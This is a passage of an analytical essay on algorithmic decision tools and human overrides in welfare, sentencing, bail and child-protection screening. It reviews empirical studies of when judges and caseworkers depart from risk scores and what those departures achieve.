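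Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. The welfare software fails the tracking condition because it would stop Tomas's payments whatever his reason for missing the appointments, and a clerk who signs 300 stops a day without reading them wouldn't fix that. But a system that reliably paused whenever a claimant gave a serious explanation, under a manager who understood how it worked, might satisfy both conditions without a clerk. Meaningful human control is therefore a better argument for people setting and changing the rules than for people deciding every exception.

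Adding a person can make responsibility less clear. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the process. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A reviewer without the time or authority to reject a recommendation may be blamed for decisions she didn't control.

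### Is a machine's judgment an insult?

Suppose the software refuses Dana, the refusal is right by every standard, and a named manager is accountable for it. Dana might still object that no one looked at her as a person. Geddes (2022) makes a version of this objection in *The Death of the Legal Subject*. Geddes argues that courts have traditionally gained credibility by carefully evaluating the individual in front of them, while predictive algorithms get their authority from patterns in populations. Geddes considers relying on those patterns incompatible with the law's commitment to individualized justice.

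The complaint assumes that people have a claim not to be judged on group statistics. Huq objects that governments routinely rely on such statistics, as when they require seat belts or vaccinations, and few people think this disrespects them. A human loan officer also generalizes from other borrowers, although less explicitly.

Huq does think the distinction matters when deciding whether a particular person did something wrong. If a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, someone who knows only that can reasonably bet that the screen was blue at noon. Someone who looked at it at noon has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen red if the screen had been red. Statistics are fine for betting, and so for predicting, but much less suitable for judging whether someone is guilty, because they would be the same if she were innocent. Drawing on other philosophers, Huq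 connects this to deterrence, since punishing people on evidence that doesn't depend on what they did gives them no incentive to behave well.

This makes the argument from respect fairly strong for findings of guilt and fairly weak for loans. Sentencing is harder to classify because it can depend on both risk and blame.

The argument also assumes that a human decision is more respectful, which isn't obvious. A hurried welfare official may discuss a claimant's failings in front of strangers, or may dislike her. Huq thinks an impersonal process might protect her dignity better, and he mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He is also wary of the word "dignity", which a 2011 survey found Supreme Court justices had used in five different senses.

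Some people want a human decision because they hope for mercy. Huq answers that nobody has a right to mercy, so it can't be the basis of a right to a human decision. But even if Tomas has no right to be let off, it seems he could still reasonably object to a process in which nobody was able to let him off. How much that objection matters depends on how the people with the power to show mercy use that power.

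### Noise, and the case for a better machine

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that human judgment is far less consistent than people assume. They distinguish bias, which pushes judgments in the same direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. In one study they cite, 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on a prison sentence in only three.

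A standard formula shows why this matters for moral exceptions:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a rule always makes sentences two years too long for a certain group of defendants. Its average squared error is 2² = 4. Suppose judges who can depart from the rule get the sentence right on average, but vary around it with a standard deviation of three years. Their average squared error is 3² = 9. Discretion has removed an injustice but made sentencing worse by this measure. If the judges varied by only one year, their average squared error would be 1, and discretion would be a clear improvement.

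The formula requires a correct sentence for comparison, and people who disagree about punishment won't agree on one. But noise can be detected without one. If one judge gives a defendant two years and another gives the same defendant nine, at least one of them is probably wrong, whatever the purpose of punishment is. Several sentences may be acceptable, but a range that wide would be hard to defend to the defendant who got nine years.

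Something like this experiment happened in American federal courts in 2005, when the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Huq cites research by Crystal Yang which found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could expect a sentence about six months longer. Some studies also found that racial disparities increased. Even if judges were tailoring sentences to facts that the guidelines ignored, that wouldn't explain why similar defendants did so much worse with one judge than with another. Huq acknowledges that deciding which disparities are unjustified requires a view about why we punish.

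The old guidelines may still have been unjust, because rules can treat everybody alike and still treat everybody too harshly. A clerk who makes one good exception for Tomas has improved things even if her colleague would have refused, but an office can't authorize only the good exceptions.

Huq's alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software shouldn't rely on flawed training data and should meet its industry's common performance standards. He would leave the details of privacy, equality and due process to further work. Auditors would look for errors across the whole system and get its rules corrected, which would also help people who never appeal. He worries that case-by-case review takes money and attention away from system-wide correction and so keeps bad software in use for longer.

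Rejecting a good tool can also do harm. Officials in Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, they gave it up in 2018 and went back to human judgment, and they then found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

I find Huq's case strong where the task is mostly prediction, as with the pipes, but weaker for recommendations about people. This is partly because he concedes that machine decisions are inappropriate where there are ethical components, and that many matters before courts have them. Dana's cut-off has an ethical component, since somebody had to decide whose losses count. Huq could say that managers should make that choice once, for everyone. That would be a good answer to Ben, who wants the bank to count borrowers' jobs, but not to Tomas, whose situation nobody considered when making the rule.

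Huq also evaluates review mainly by whether it reduces errors. He cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made predictions less accurate, but accuracy is a poor test of overrides made for moral reasons. He suggests that people's demand simply to deal with a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference".

### What people want, and why

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies, mostly with Americans and Canadians recruited online. Participants read about a person or a machine making a serious decision and rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that person or machine to make it. Each study in the table had about 240 participants before exclusions. The last column gives Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the average ratings for the person and the machine, divided by the typical spread of the ratings.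 By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Decision | Person | Machine | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

The aversion persisted when the machine made the same choice as the doctor and the child recovered, so it wasn't just a fear of bad outcomes. Bigman and Gray think that people object partly because machines seem unable to think fully or to feel. Participants who saw less of a mind in the decision-maker tended to find its decisions less acceptable. But when the researchers gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people rated it as somewhat more able to feel, with no statistically significant change in how acceptable they found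 it. That weakens the explanation, though the voice may also have unsettled people.

Most participants were happy for the computer to advise the doctor. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 picked a doctor advised by the computer, 32 picked the doctor alone and 4 picked the computer. Accuracy also mattered when people could compare the two: 7 percent chose the computer when both had a 75 percent success rate, but 72 percent did when the computer's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75. But in a version where each participant rated only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference.

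Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, suggest a different reason for the aversion to algorithms. People expect algorithms to maximize some measured outcome and ignore everything else, they think, and dislike this when a decision has moral weight. In their first study, 707 people rated how likely a human employee and an algorithm were to make a health insurer's decisions this way. The algorithm scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. In a second study, 706 people rated how likely they would be to leave an insurer that started using an algorithm. The average was 1.81 out of 5 if the algorithm chose who received advertisements and 3.38 if it decided whether to cover a prescribed medicine.

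The most useful test involved 1,605 people and covered only the decision about medicines. Some of them read that the new decision-maker would follow instructions to maximize measurable outcomes. When the decision-maker was a human employee, this raised the average intention to leave from 2.10 to 2.66, or about 0.55 standard deviations. When it was an algorithm, the average rose only from 2.91 to 3.08, or about 0.15 standard deviations, presumably because people already assumed that algorithms maximize. So people object to maximizing even by humans, but they still preferred the human maximizer to an algorithm with no such instructions, which the theory doesn't fully explain.

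Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022) tested directly whether people value a human decision-maker or the freedom to make exceptions. They ran two laboratory experiments with 90 students each. Pairs of "workers" earned money by positioning sliders on a screen, and the computer doubled the earnings of one worker, chosen at random. Other students, the "deciders", had already voted on rules for sharing each pair's earnings, such as equal shares or payment by merit, and a lottery had picked one rule. The workers didn't know which rule it was, but for a small fee they could choose who would apply it.

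In the first experiment, 60 workers could choose between a computer that would apply the rule automatically and a human who could switch to another rule after seeing what each worker had earned. Fifty-five percent paid for the human, 18 percent paid for the computer and the rest had no preference. In the second experiment, with 58 workers, the human would lose all of her pay for switching. This time only 14 percent chose the human, 19 percent chose the computer and 67 percent had no preference. Workers apparently wanted a human mainly because she was free to depart from the rule.

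That fits the argument from equity better than the argument from respect. If being judged by a machine were insulting in itself, we would expect the workers to have preferred even a rule-bound human. But the workers were students at a technical university dividing a few euros, and they might feel differently about a machine that decided whether they got parole.

### Wanting discretion and benefiting from it

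The behavior of the deciders in the sharing experiments suggests that people can want human discretion without getting anything from it. Four of the 20 deciders who could switch rules freely did so, as did one of the 15 who had to give up their pay to switch. All five went back to the rule they had originally voted for. The workers had paid for a person who would respond to their particular case, but those who got a switch seem to have got that person's general opinion about fairness instead.

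The workers may also have wanted discretion for different reasons. Those who ended up with a free human decider positioned an average of about 19 sliders correctly, compared with 28 for those who got the computer (*d* = 0.62). The researchers suspect that low performers were hoping for mercy. A merciful decider would have helped them at their partners' expense, so their preference is weak evidence about whether the resulting division was fair.

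Someone who imagines a human reviewer probably pictures one who sees what is special about her case, and is less likely to picture Dev, or the judge who would have given her nine years when his colleague would have given two. A claimant also cannot detect noise from her own case alone, because she never sees the decision that the clerk at the next desk would have made.

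## How judges depart from risk scores

Economists have used court records covering many thousands of sentences to work out which recommendations judges reject and for which defendants. The clearest measured case of moral override comes from Virginia, where judges were lenient with young defendants even though youth raised their risk scores. Elsewhere, bail judges who were legally required to consider only risk mostly did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

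### A checkbox on a sentencing form

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the state aimed to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and it chose a risk score to pick them. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal Judicature, no state had built such a score into its sentencing guidelines before.

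Courts across the state began using the score in July 2002. It covered people with drug, theft or fraud convictions and no record of violence, if the guidelines would otherwise have sent them to jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points on a worksheet. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 added for five or more previous incarcerations. If the total was below a cut-off, the cover sheet had a tick next to "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". That meant probation or, for some people facing prison, a shorter stay in jail.

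Judges could ignore the tick. They had to give a written reason only for a sentence outside the guidelines, and for a low-risk defendant the guidelines accepted both diversion and the ordinary sentence. So judges generally had to explain diverting somebody with a high score, but didn't have to explain refusing to divert somebody with a low one.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the diversion recommendation by comparing defendants just above the risk-score cut-off with those just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off is probably due to the recommendation. Defendants just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after sentencing, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. But judges followed only 44 percent of the recommendations for diversion, and they diverted 16 percent of the defendants who had no such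 recommendation.

The second comparison was between the two years before July 2002 and the two years after. Sentencing might have changed for other reasons, so the two economists subtracted the change among defendants who weren't eligible for a score. If incarceration had risen by 3 points in both groups, for example, the estimated effect of the score would be zero. To see whether the score affected young people differently, they also subtracted the change for older defendants from the change for defendants under 23. If the score raised incarceration by 3 points for the young and lowered it by 1 point for older defendants, the relative rise for the young would be 4 points.

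### What full compliance would have done to the young

The actual relative rise for the young was 4 points. Stevenson and Doleac then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. They assigned no jail or prison time to anyone below the cut-off, and everyone above it a typical sentence for people with the same score and guideline range.

| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | What happened | Full compliance |
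|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

So the judges' overrides prevented almost three-quarters of the relative rise in incarceration.

These figures come from the 2019 working paper. The 53 percent is the least certain, since another passage of the paper gives about 45 percent. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), which accompanies the published version, puts the actual rise in incarceration at 4 to 5 points, depending on the number of years of data. It also includes simulations using four other definitions of full compliance. In one, low-risk defendants who were facing prison get a year in jail instead of going free. Across these definitions, the relative rise for the young ranges from 8 to 16 points, and their sentences lengthen by about 23 to 74 percent. In every simulation, the young do worse under full compliance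 than they actually did, but how much worse depends heavily on the definition of compliance.

The young defendants' loss is relative, and part of it is just the older defendants' gain, since following every recommendation would have kept many older defendants out of jail. In the simulation that diverts all low-risk defendants, incarceration falls by 19 points overall, while the rate for young defendants rises by 12 points relative to everyone else's. Together these figures imply that young people would also have gone to jail less often than before, by roughly 10 points. Under a different definition, they would have gone somewhat more often. When judges departed from the tool, they therefore spared some young people it rated as risky and jailed a good many older people it rated as safe. In the abstract of their 2024 published version, Stevenson and Doleac list less incarceration as a benefit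 of strict adherence and longer sentences for youth as a drawback.

### Was it mercy?

There is decent evidence that judges' leniency toward the young was a moral override rather than a disagreement about risk. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline range, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. They also favored women and the unemployed. Stevenson and Doleac used a more flexible statistical method to build a second risk score from the court records, to test whether judges were identifying people whose risk the official tool had wrongly estimated. The second score didn't help predict which recommendations judges rejected. Any better information judges had about risk was not in those records.

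Leniency toward the young fits a long tradition of treating them as less to blame, and culpability played the same role in the invented sentencing model. But the judges may not have realized how directly the tool worked against that tradition. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) explains that youth raises the risk score, although judges normally count it in a defendant's favor. Stevenson had described this problem in an earlier paper with the law professor Christopher Slobogin. A judge who sees "high risk" and doesn't know that much of it comes from the defendant's age may take it as a sign of bad character, and end up punishing the defendant for being young.

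Some departures had practical causes. *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews about the Virginia tool, found that its use depended partly on whether a community had alternative programs. A judge in a county with no drug treatment may jail a low-risk defendant because there is nowhere else to send her. Most felony convictions in the state also come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence the two sides have already agreed on, so some of the leniency credited to judges in the data must have come from prosecutors.

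Judges' freedom to depart from risk scores also produced racial disparities, which are much harder to defend because race is not a legitimate objective that the scores omit. Among defendants without a recommendation for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with the same score and guideline range. In the published appendix, Black defendants' sentences are about 12 percent longer than those of other defendants with the same score and range. By the same calculation, sentences for defendants under 23 are about 23 percent shorter. The racial gap in sentence length remains after Stevenson and Doleac adjust for which judge heard the case and for an alternative risk score that includes race.

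Forbidding overrides might not have fixed this, because Black defendants also had higher scores on average. In the main simulation, full compliance raises their chance of incarceration by almost 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, though the effect disappears under some other definitions. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in the racial gap from the tool's actual use. Among the judges who responded most to the recommendations, however, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, and their relative sentence length rose by about 17 percent.

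### Did leniency cost public safety?

Virginia's risk score was meant to help the state use its prison beds for riskier people. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders didn't change, and reoffending doesn't appear to have changed either. The working paper reported a statistically significant rise of about 1 percentage point in new felony convictions within three years, but the estimate in the published appendix is 0.8 points and could easily be due to chance.

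Stevenson and Doleac think the judges' leniency partly explains the lack of improvement. If judges won't act on one of the strongest predictors of crime, a tool that relies on it can't achieve much. They also found that people just above the cut-off, who got harsher sentences, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. Locking people up prevented some crime, so the judges' leniency presumably led to more of it.

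Full compliance with the tool would not obviously have been safer. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, reports that in the published simulation, following every recommendation for diversion led to slightly more reoffending, because fewer people were behind bars. The tool was also a weak predictor. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it would rank the reoffender as higher risk about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure for the economists' more sophisticated score was 59 percent. A judge who overrides such a tool for a moral reason therefore gives up rather little accuracy.

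Judges seem to have lost interest in the risk assessment tool. They followed 45 to 50 percent of its recommendations for diversion in the early years but only 35 to 40 percent later. One judge, asked about it in an interview, replied, "I also don't go to psychics."

### Comparing a bail judge with an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied a large city on the US East Coast where bail judges get a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. Their study came out as a working paper in 2023 and in final form in 2025. They define misconduct as missing court or getting arrested for a new crime before trial.

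To separate skill from leniency, they compared each judge with a version of the algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Take a judge who releases 80 of every 100 defendants. Rank defendants by the algorithm's risk score, and find the cut-off that would also release 80 of every 100.
2. Work out what the misconduct rate would be if everyone below that cut-off went free. This is the difficult step, because judges detained some of those people. But judges here, like those in New York, get cases almost at random and so see a similar mix. Suppose that judges who release 80 percent of these low-scoring defendants have a misconduct rate of 14 percent among the people they release, and judges who release 90 percent have a rate of 15 percent. Extending the line to 100 percent gives a rate of 16 percent.
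3. Compare that with the judge's actual record. If 18.4 percent of the people she released went on to miss court or get arrested, her choices added 2.4 points of misconduct without releasing anyone extra.
4. Do the same for every judge, at every judge's own release rate, and allow for luck before counting how many beat the algorithm.

The real average increase in misconduct was also 2.4 points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than rejecting recommendations at random.

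The second step assumes that the line continues in the same direction, which nobody can observe. Angelova and colleagues also tried curves instead of straight lines, and a version that extends the data only as far as the most lenient judge and calculates best and worst cases for the rest. The results were similar.

A different objection is that arrests are a poor measure of crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that American arrest data are racially biased, so predicting arrests less accurately is not necessarily a real loss. A judge who discounts a score because police heavily patrol the defendant's neighborhood might be right about his behavior and still look wrong in the data. This probably isn't the main explanation for the bail results, since the judges did about as badly when the researchers counted only missed court dates.

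### What the better judges did

The judges who outperformed the algorithm were hard to identify in advance. They resembled the others in demographics, politics and experience, and some were lenient and some strict. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better and worse judges rejected recommendations about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. To test this, the researchers trained a new algorithm to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded data alone. The better judges outperformed the algorithm trained to imitate them, so something outside the recorded data was helping them. Whatever the worse judges were adding was mostly noise, since they did worse than the algorithm that imitated their decisions.

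The worse judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct. They also relied more on cash bail, which can free dangerous defendants who have money and hold harmless ones who don't. The better judges more often released people on condition that they get counseling or addiction treatment. When the researchers asked judges what they considered in setting cash bail, the better ones put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay, while the worse ones put far more on demographic factors such as race.

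These findings are only suggestive, since the study covered 62 judges and the better group was about six people. Still, their advantage resembles the broken-leg example more than superior intuition. They had relevant facts that weren't in the formula, and they ignored most of the irrelevant ones.

### Why the two studies don't conflict

The judges in the Virginia study and the bail study were doing different jobs, so the first should not be read as a defense of judges' discretion or the second as an argument for abolishing it. Counting misconduct is a fair way to grade a bail judge who may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. By that measure, a sentencing judge in Virginia would score worse each time she spared a 19-year-old because he was less to blame, even if she knew exactly how risky he was.

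The two studies largely agree about prediction. The Virginia judges showed no sign of predicting reoffending better than the tool. They may well have been mediocre forecasters with a legitimate aim that the tool left out.

It is harder to say how many of the bail judges' bad overrides were made for moral reasons. Reluctance to jail the young probably isn't the main cause, because the judges look no better when the comparison is only among defendants of similar age. The finding that most judges do no better than chance doesn't rule out moral reasons. Suppose a judge releases everyone who looks after a sick parent, and looking after a sick parent is unrelated to the risk of misconduct. Her overrides would predict misconduct no better or worse than chance, even though she had a moral reason for them, albeit one that the law in that city doesn't allow.

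The worse judges mentioned race and out-of-state addresses to the researchers. Neither seems likely to be a neglected moral consideration, so their answers give this defense little support.

### Recommendations as cover against blame

A recommendation can also change the consequences a judge faces if a decision turns out badly. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates this effect from that of the information in a score. Kentucky's bail judges already had access to each defendant's risk level before June 2011, when the state began recommending that they not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk levels meant the same as before, so if judges cared only about information, the recommendations should have made no difference.

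Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk ones. Part of that increase came about because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had probably been ignoring. Albright used cases near the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't, to estimate that judges had been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases before the policy. After allowing for the other 20 percent, Albright concluded that the recommendations alone had increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

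Albright also looked at people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors. Judges could see without software that these people were low-risk, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 points for them.

Albright argues that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed it. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges might instead have followed the recommendation because they took it as a statement of what the state wanted, or because doing so was easier.

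Evidence from Virginia offers some support for the blame theory. The state had a separate tool for sex offenders that could change the guidelines only in the direction of harsher sentences. A high score raised the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent. Yet after courts adopted the tool in 2001, sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent, according to the 2019 working paper. Judges apparently took the absence of a high score as a kind of permission to be more lenient. That fits the "Willie Horton hypothesis", which several judges suggested to Stevenson and Doleac.

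The fear of blame is easier to see in judges who face re-election. In a 2013 study of Washington State, the economists Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found that sentences for serious crimes were about 10 percent longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning. Departures above the sentencing guidelines became about 50 percent more common over the cycle. Fear explains this better than a sincere belief about the defendants, because an approaching election doesn't make them more dangerous or more blameworthy.

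A risk score gives a judge cover for leniency only when the score is low. A judge who releases a low-scoring defendant can point to the score. A judge who spares a high-scoring 19-year-old is more exposed than she would be without a score, because a journalist can write that she ignored a warning. So a tool that makes judges more merciful on average can still discourage mercy when a judge believes, on moral grounds, that a high-scoring defendant deserves it. Virginia's judges were lenient toward the young anyway, though they may have had less to fear than judges in Washington. Virginia's legislature reappoints them every eight years, and voters have no direct say.

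### A randomized trial

All of these studies depend on finding comparable cases in old records. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) instead analyzes a randomized trial. The judge received a report from the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and decided without it in others. The assessment is a widely used pretrial tool that adds up points for nine risk factors. The judge could release a defendant on a signature alone or require a small or large cash bond.

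Judges who received the report followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time. This figure overstates the report's influence, because a judge who had never seen it would also have agreed with it in many cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges with the tool made about as many mistakes in both directions as judges without it across 1,891 cases. The researchers also found no clear effect by sex or race.

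Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as a sign that such tools have had at most modest effects on judges. They also see little evidence of automation bias in court, and they cite Virginia, where the tool's influence shrank over time. Their conclusion fits the trial better than it fits Kentucky, where the recommendations changed many decisions. This may be partly because Kentucky's recommendations all pushed toward leniency, and judges most need protection from blame when they are lenient.

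A later analysis of the trial found that the tool alone would have done worse than the judges' own decisions, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the algorithm did better than nine out of ten judges. A court that banned overrides because of that result could make its decisions less accurate if it used a worse algorithm.

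## How child protection workers use a screening score

When someone reports a neglected child to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. An unnecessary investigation can traumatize the family, and a missed one can leave a child in danger. Since August 2016, workers have had a risk score to help them decide. For part of that time, the score was sometimes wrong without the workers knowing, so researchers could test whether people can tell a good score from a bad one, which court records rarely reveal.

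### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that state law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. The score therefore matters only for the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect and make up about 85 percent of the total. For these, the worker reviews the allegation and the family's records and then runs the tool.

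The tool uses county records of earlier child protection cases, court appearances, jail and other services, but not race. It predicts the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It turns that chance into a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score of any child in the household.

For most reports, the tool displays a score without a recommendation. But if the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen displays "High Risk Protocol" instead, and the county investigates by default unless a supervisor approves an override. If the score is low and the family has no young children, the tool recommends against investigating, and workers can reject that recommendation without a supervisor's approval. The investigators who later visit a family never see the score.

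### When the screen displayed the wrong score

In early versions of the tool, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could look as if it had hardly any. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The workers didn't know about the fault, although they could look up the correct records themselves.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, because deliberately displaying false scores for real children would be unethical. The researchers worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the displayed score for about 11,800 reports up to December 2017.

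The county investigated 66 percent of the cases the screen marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low later received services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

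So workers weren't simply following the score on the screen, but it is less clear that they were spotting mistakes. A worker who never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern, because her decisions and the correct score would both depend on the family's real history.

The workers as a group did not ignore the tool. After adopting it, the county investigated 71 percent of families whose correct score called for mandatory investigation, up from 58 percent. But it investigated about the same share of these families whatever score the screen displayed, so the displayed score can't explain much of the rise. Perhaps the tool made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

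The workers were also much better at catching scores that understated the danger than scores that overstated it. Except at the top of the scale, they treated scores that were too high much like correct ones. They still investigated more than half of the families that the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation.

All of this concerns factual overrides, since De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly judged workers against the tool's own corrected score.

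### Senior workers followed the score less

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought workers coped with the fault partly because they had learned the job before the tool existed. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested whether experience made a difference. They compared 11 senior workers, who had each handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior workers who started later and 49 temporary workers.

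The senior workers' decisions matched the scores less closely, and they favored investigating more often at every score. But Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that the senior workers were better at compensating for the fault, which lasted until February 2019. This is mildly reassuring about staff who have never worked without the tool, although a comparison of 11 people with 16 could easily miss a real difference.

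The senior workers may have known things the score left out, or they may have been more cautious. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave senior staff more complex cases. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of which children were mistreated, so they could not say whose decisions were better.

### Who narrowed the racial gap?

About half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of its residents are Black. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares workers' decisions between 2016 and 2018 with a policy of investigating everyone with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 71 percent of the Black children and 51 percent of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated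 61.8 percent of the Black children and 52.8 percent of the white children, a gap of 9 points.

Workers departed from this imaginary rule in both directions. Of all Black children, they declined to investigate 22.3 percent despite a high score and investigated 13.1 percent despite a low one. For white children, the figures were 17.6 percent and 19.5 percent. The 19.5 is based on the paper's totals; its text gives 29.5, which doesn't fit them. Overrides therefore lowered the investigation rate for Black children by about 9 percentage points and raised it for white children by about 2.

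In April 2022 the county told the researchers that their data contained errors in the numbers identifying each child, and gave them a better dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every analysis with the new data. The gap became 17.9 points for the algorithm alone and 7.1 for workers using it. The algorithm alone had looked more accurate than the workers in the original data, at 51.0 percent against 46.5, but looked slightly less accurate in the new data, at 48.4 percent against 50.4. The researchers no longer think their data can show which is more accurate.

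Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Using almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019, they found that the county had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child, and that introducing the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. They object that the algorithm-only comparison is "purely theoretical", because the tool's designers never meant it to work without human supervision. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county.

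The findings are compatible because they use different baselines:

| Black-white gap in investigation rates, in points | Algorithm alone | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 20 | 11.3 | 9 |
| Stapleton and colleagues (revised data) | 17.9 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | not estimated | 10.9 | about 7.6 |

A tool with a larger racial gap than the workers could still help them reduce theirs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the hotline gets reports about 100 Black and 100 white families, and 60 of the Black families and 40 of the white ones have high scores. Without the tool, workers investigate 42 of the high-scoring Black families (70 percent) and 24 of the high-scoring white ones (60 percent). They also investigate 16 Black and 18 white families with low scores. In total, they investigate 58 Black and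 42 white families, a gap of 16 points.

Now a default raises the investigation rate for all high-scoring families to 75 percent, and nothing else changes. The totals become 61 and 48, and the gap falls to 13 points, because workers investigate high-scoring Black and white families at the same rate. But if the county investigated every high-scoring family and no others, the totals would be 60 and 40, a gap of 20 points.

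Something like this probably happened in Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that most of the narrowing was among families with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds. Most of these families were subject to the default.

### Choosing the baseline

A county considering a tool should compare it with what its workers do now. A county that already has one and is considering abolishing overrides needs the algorithm-only comparison, which is hypothetical because nobody has tried that rule. So the objection by Rittenhouse and colleagues applies to using the 20-point gap to condemn the tool, but not to using it to defend workers' authority to depart from the score.

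The size of the gap under the hypothetical rule depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 15 gives nearly the widest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20, but Cheng and colleagues found that the workers' gap was narrower than the algorithm's at every cut-off in that range.

Their title could still mislead by claiming that workers "reduce" the algorithm's disparities. The gap in workers' decisions was already much narrower than the algorithm's before they saw any scores. They may have carried on as before, without noticing or correcting any bias in the tool.

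The baselines also don't explain every difference in the table. Stapleton and colleagues' revised figures imply that the gap shrank by only 0.7 points when the tool arrived, while Rittenhouse and colleagues put the reduction at 3.3. Both compare workers with earlier workers, but Stapleton and colleagues counted children from 2015 to 2018, and Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports over a much longer period. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the overall gap widened again after its initial drop, although the improvement among high-scoring families lasted. The evidence is therefore fairly good that the tool did not widen the gap, but weaker that it cut the gap by a third.

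A narrower gap is not necessarily fairer, either. If Black children in the county face more danger, perhaps because their families are poorer, investigating both groups equally often would leave some Black children without help. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing children with the same potential for later mistreatment. On that measure, the gap fell from 8.8–10.4 points to 6.2–7.2 points.

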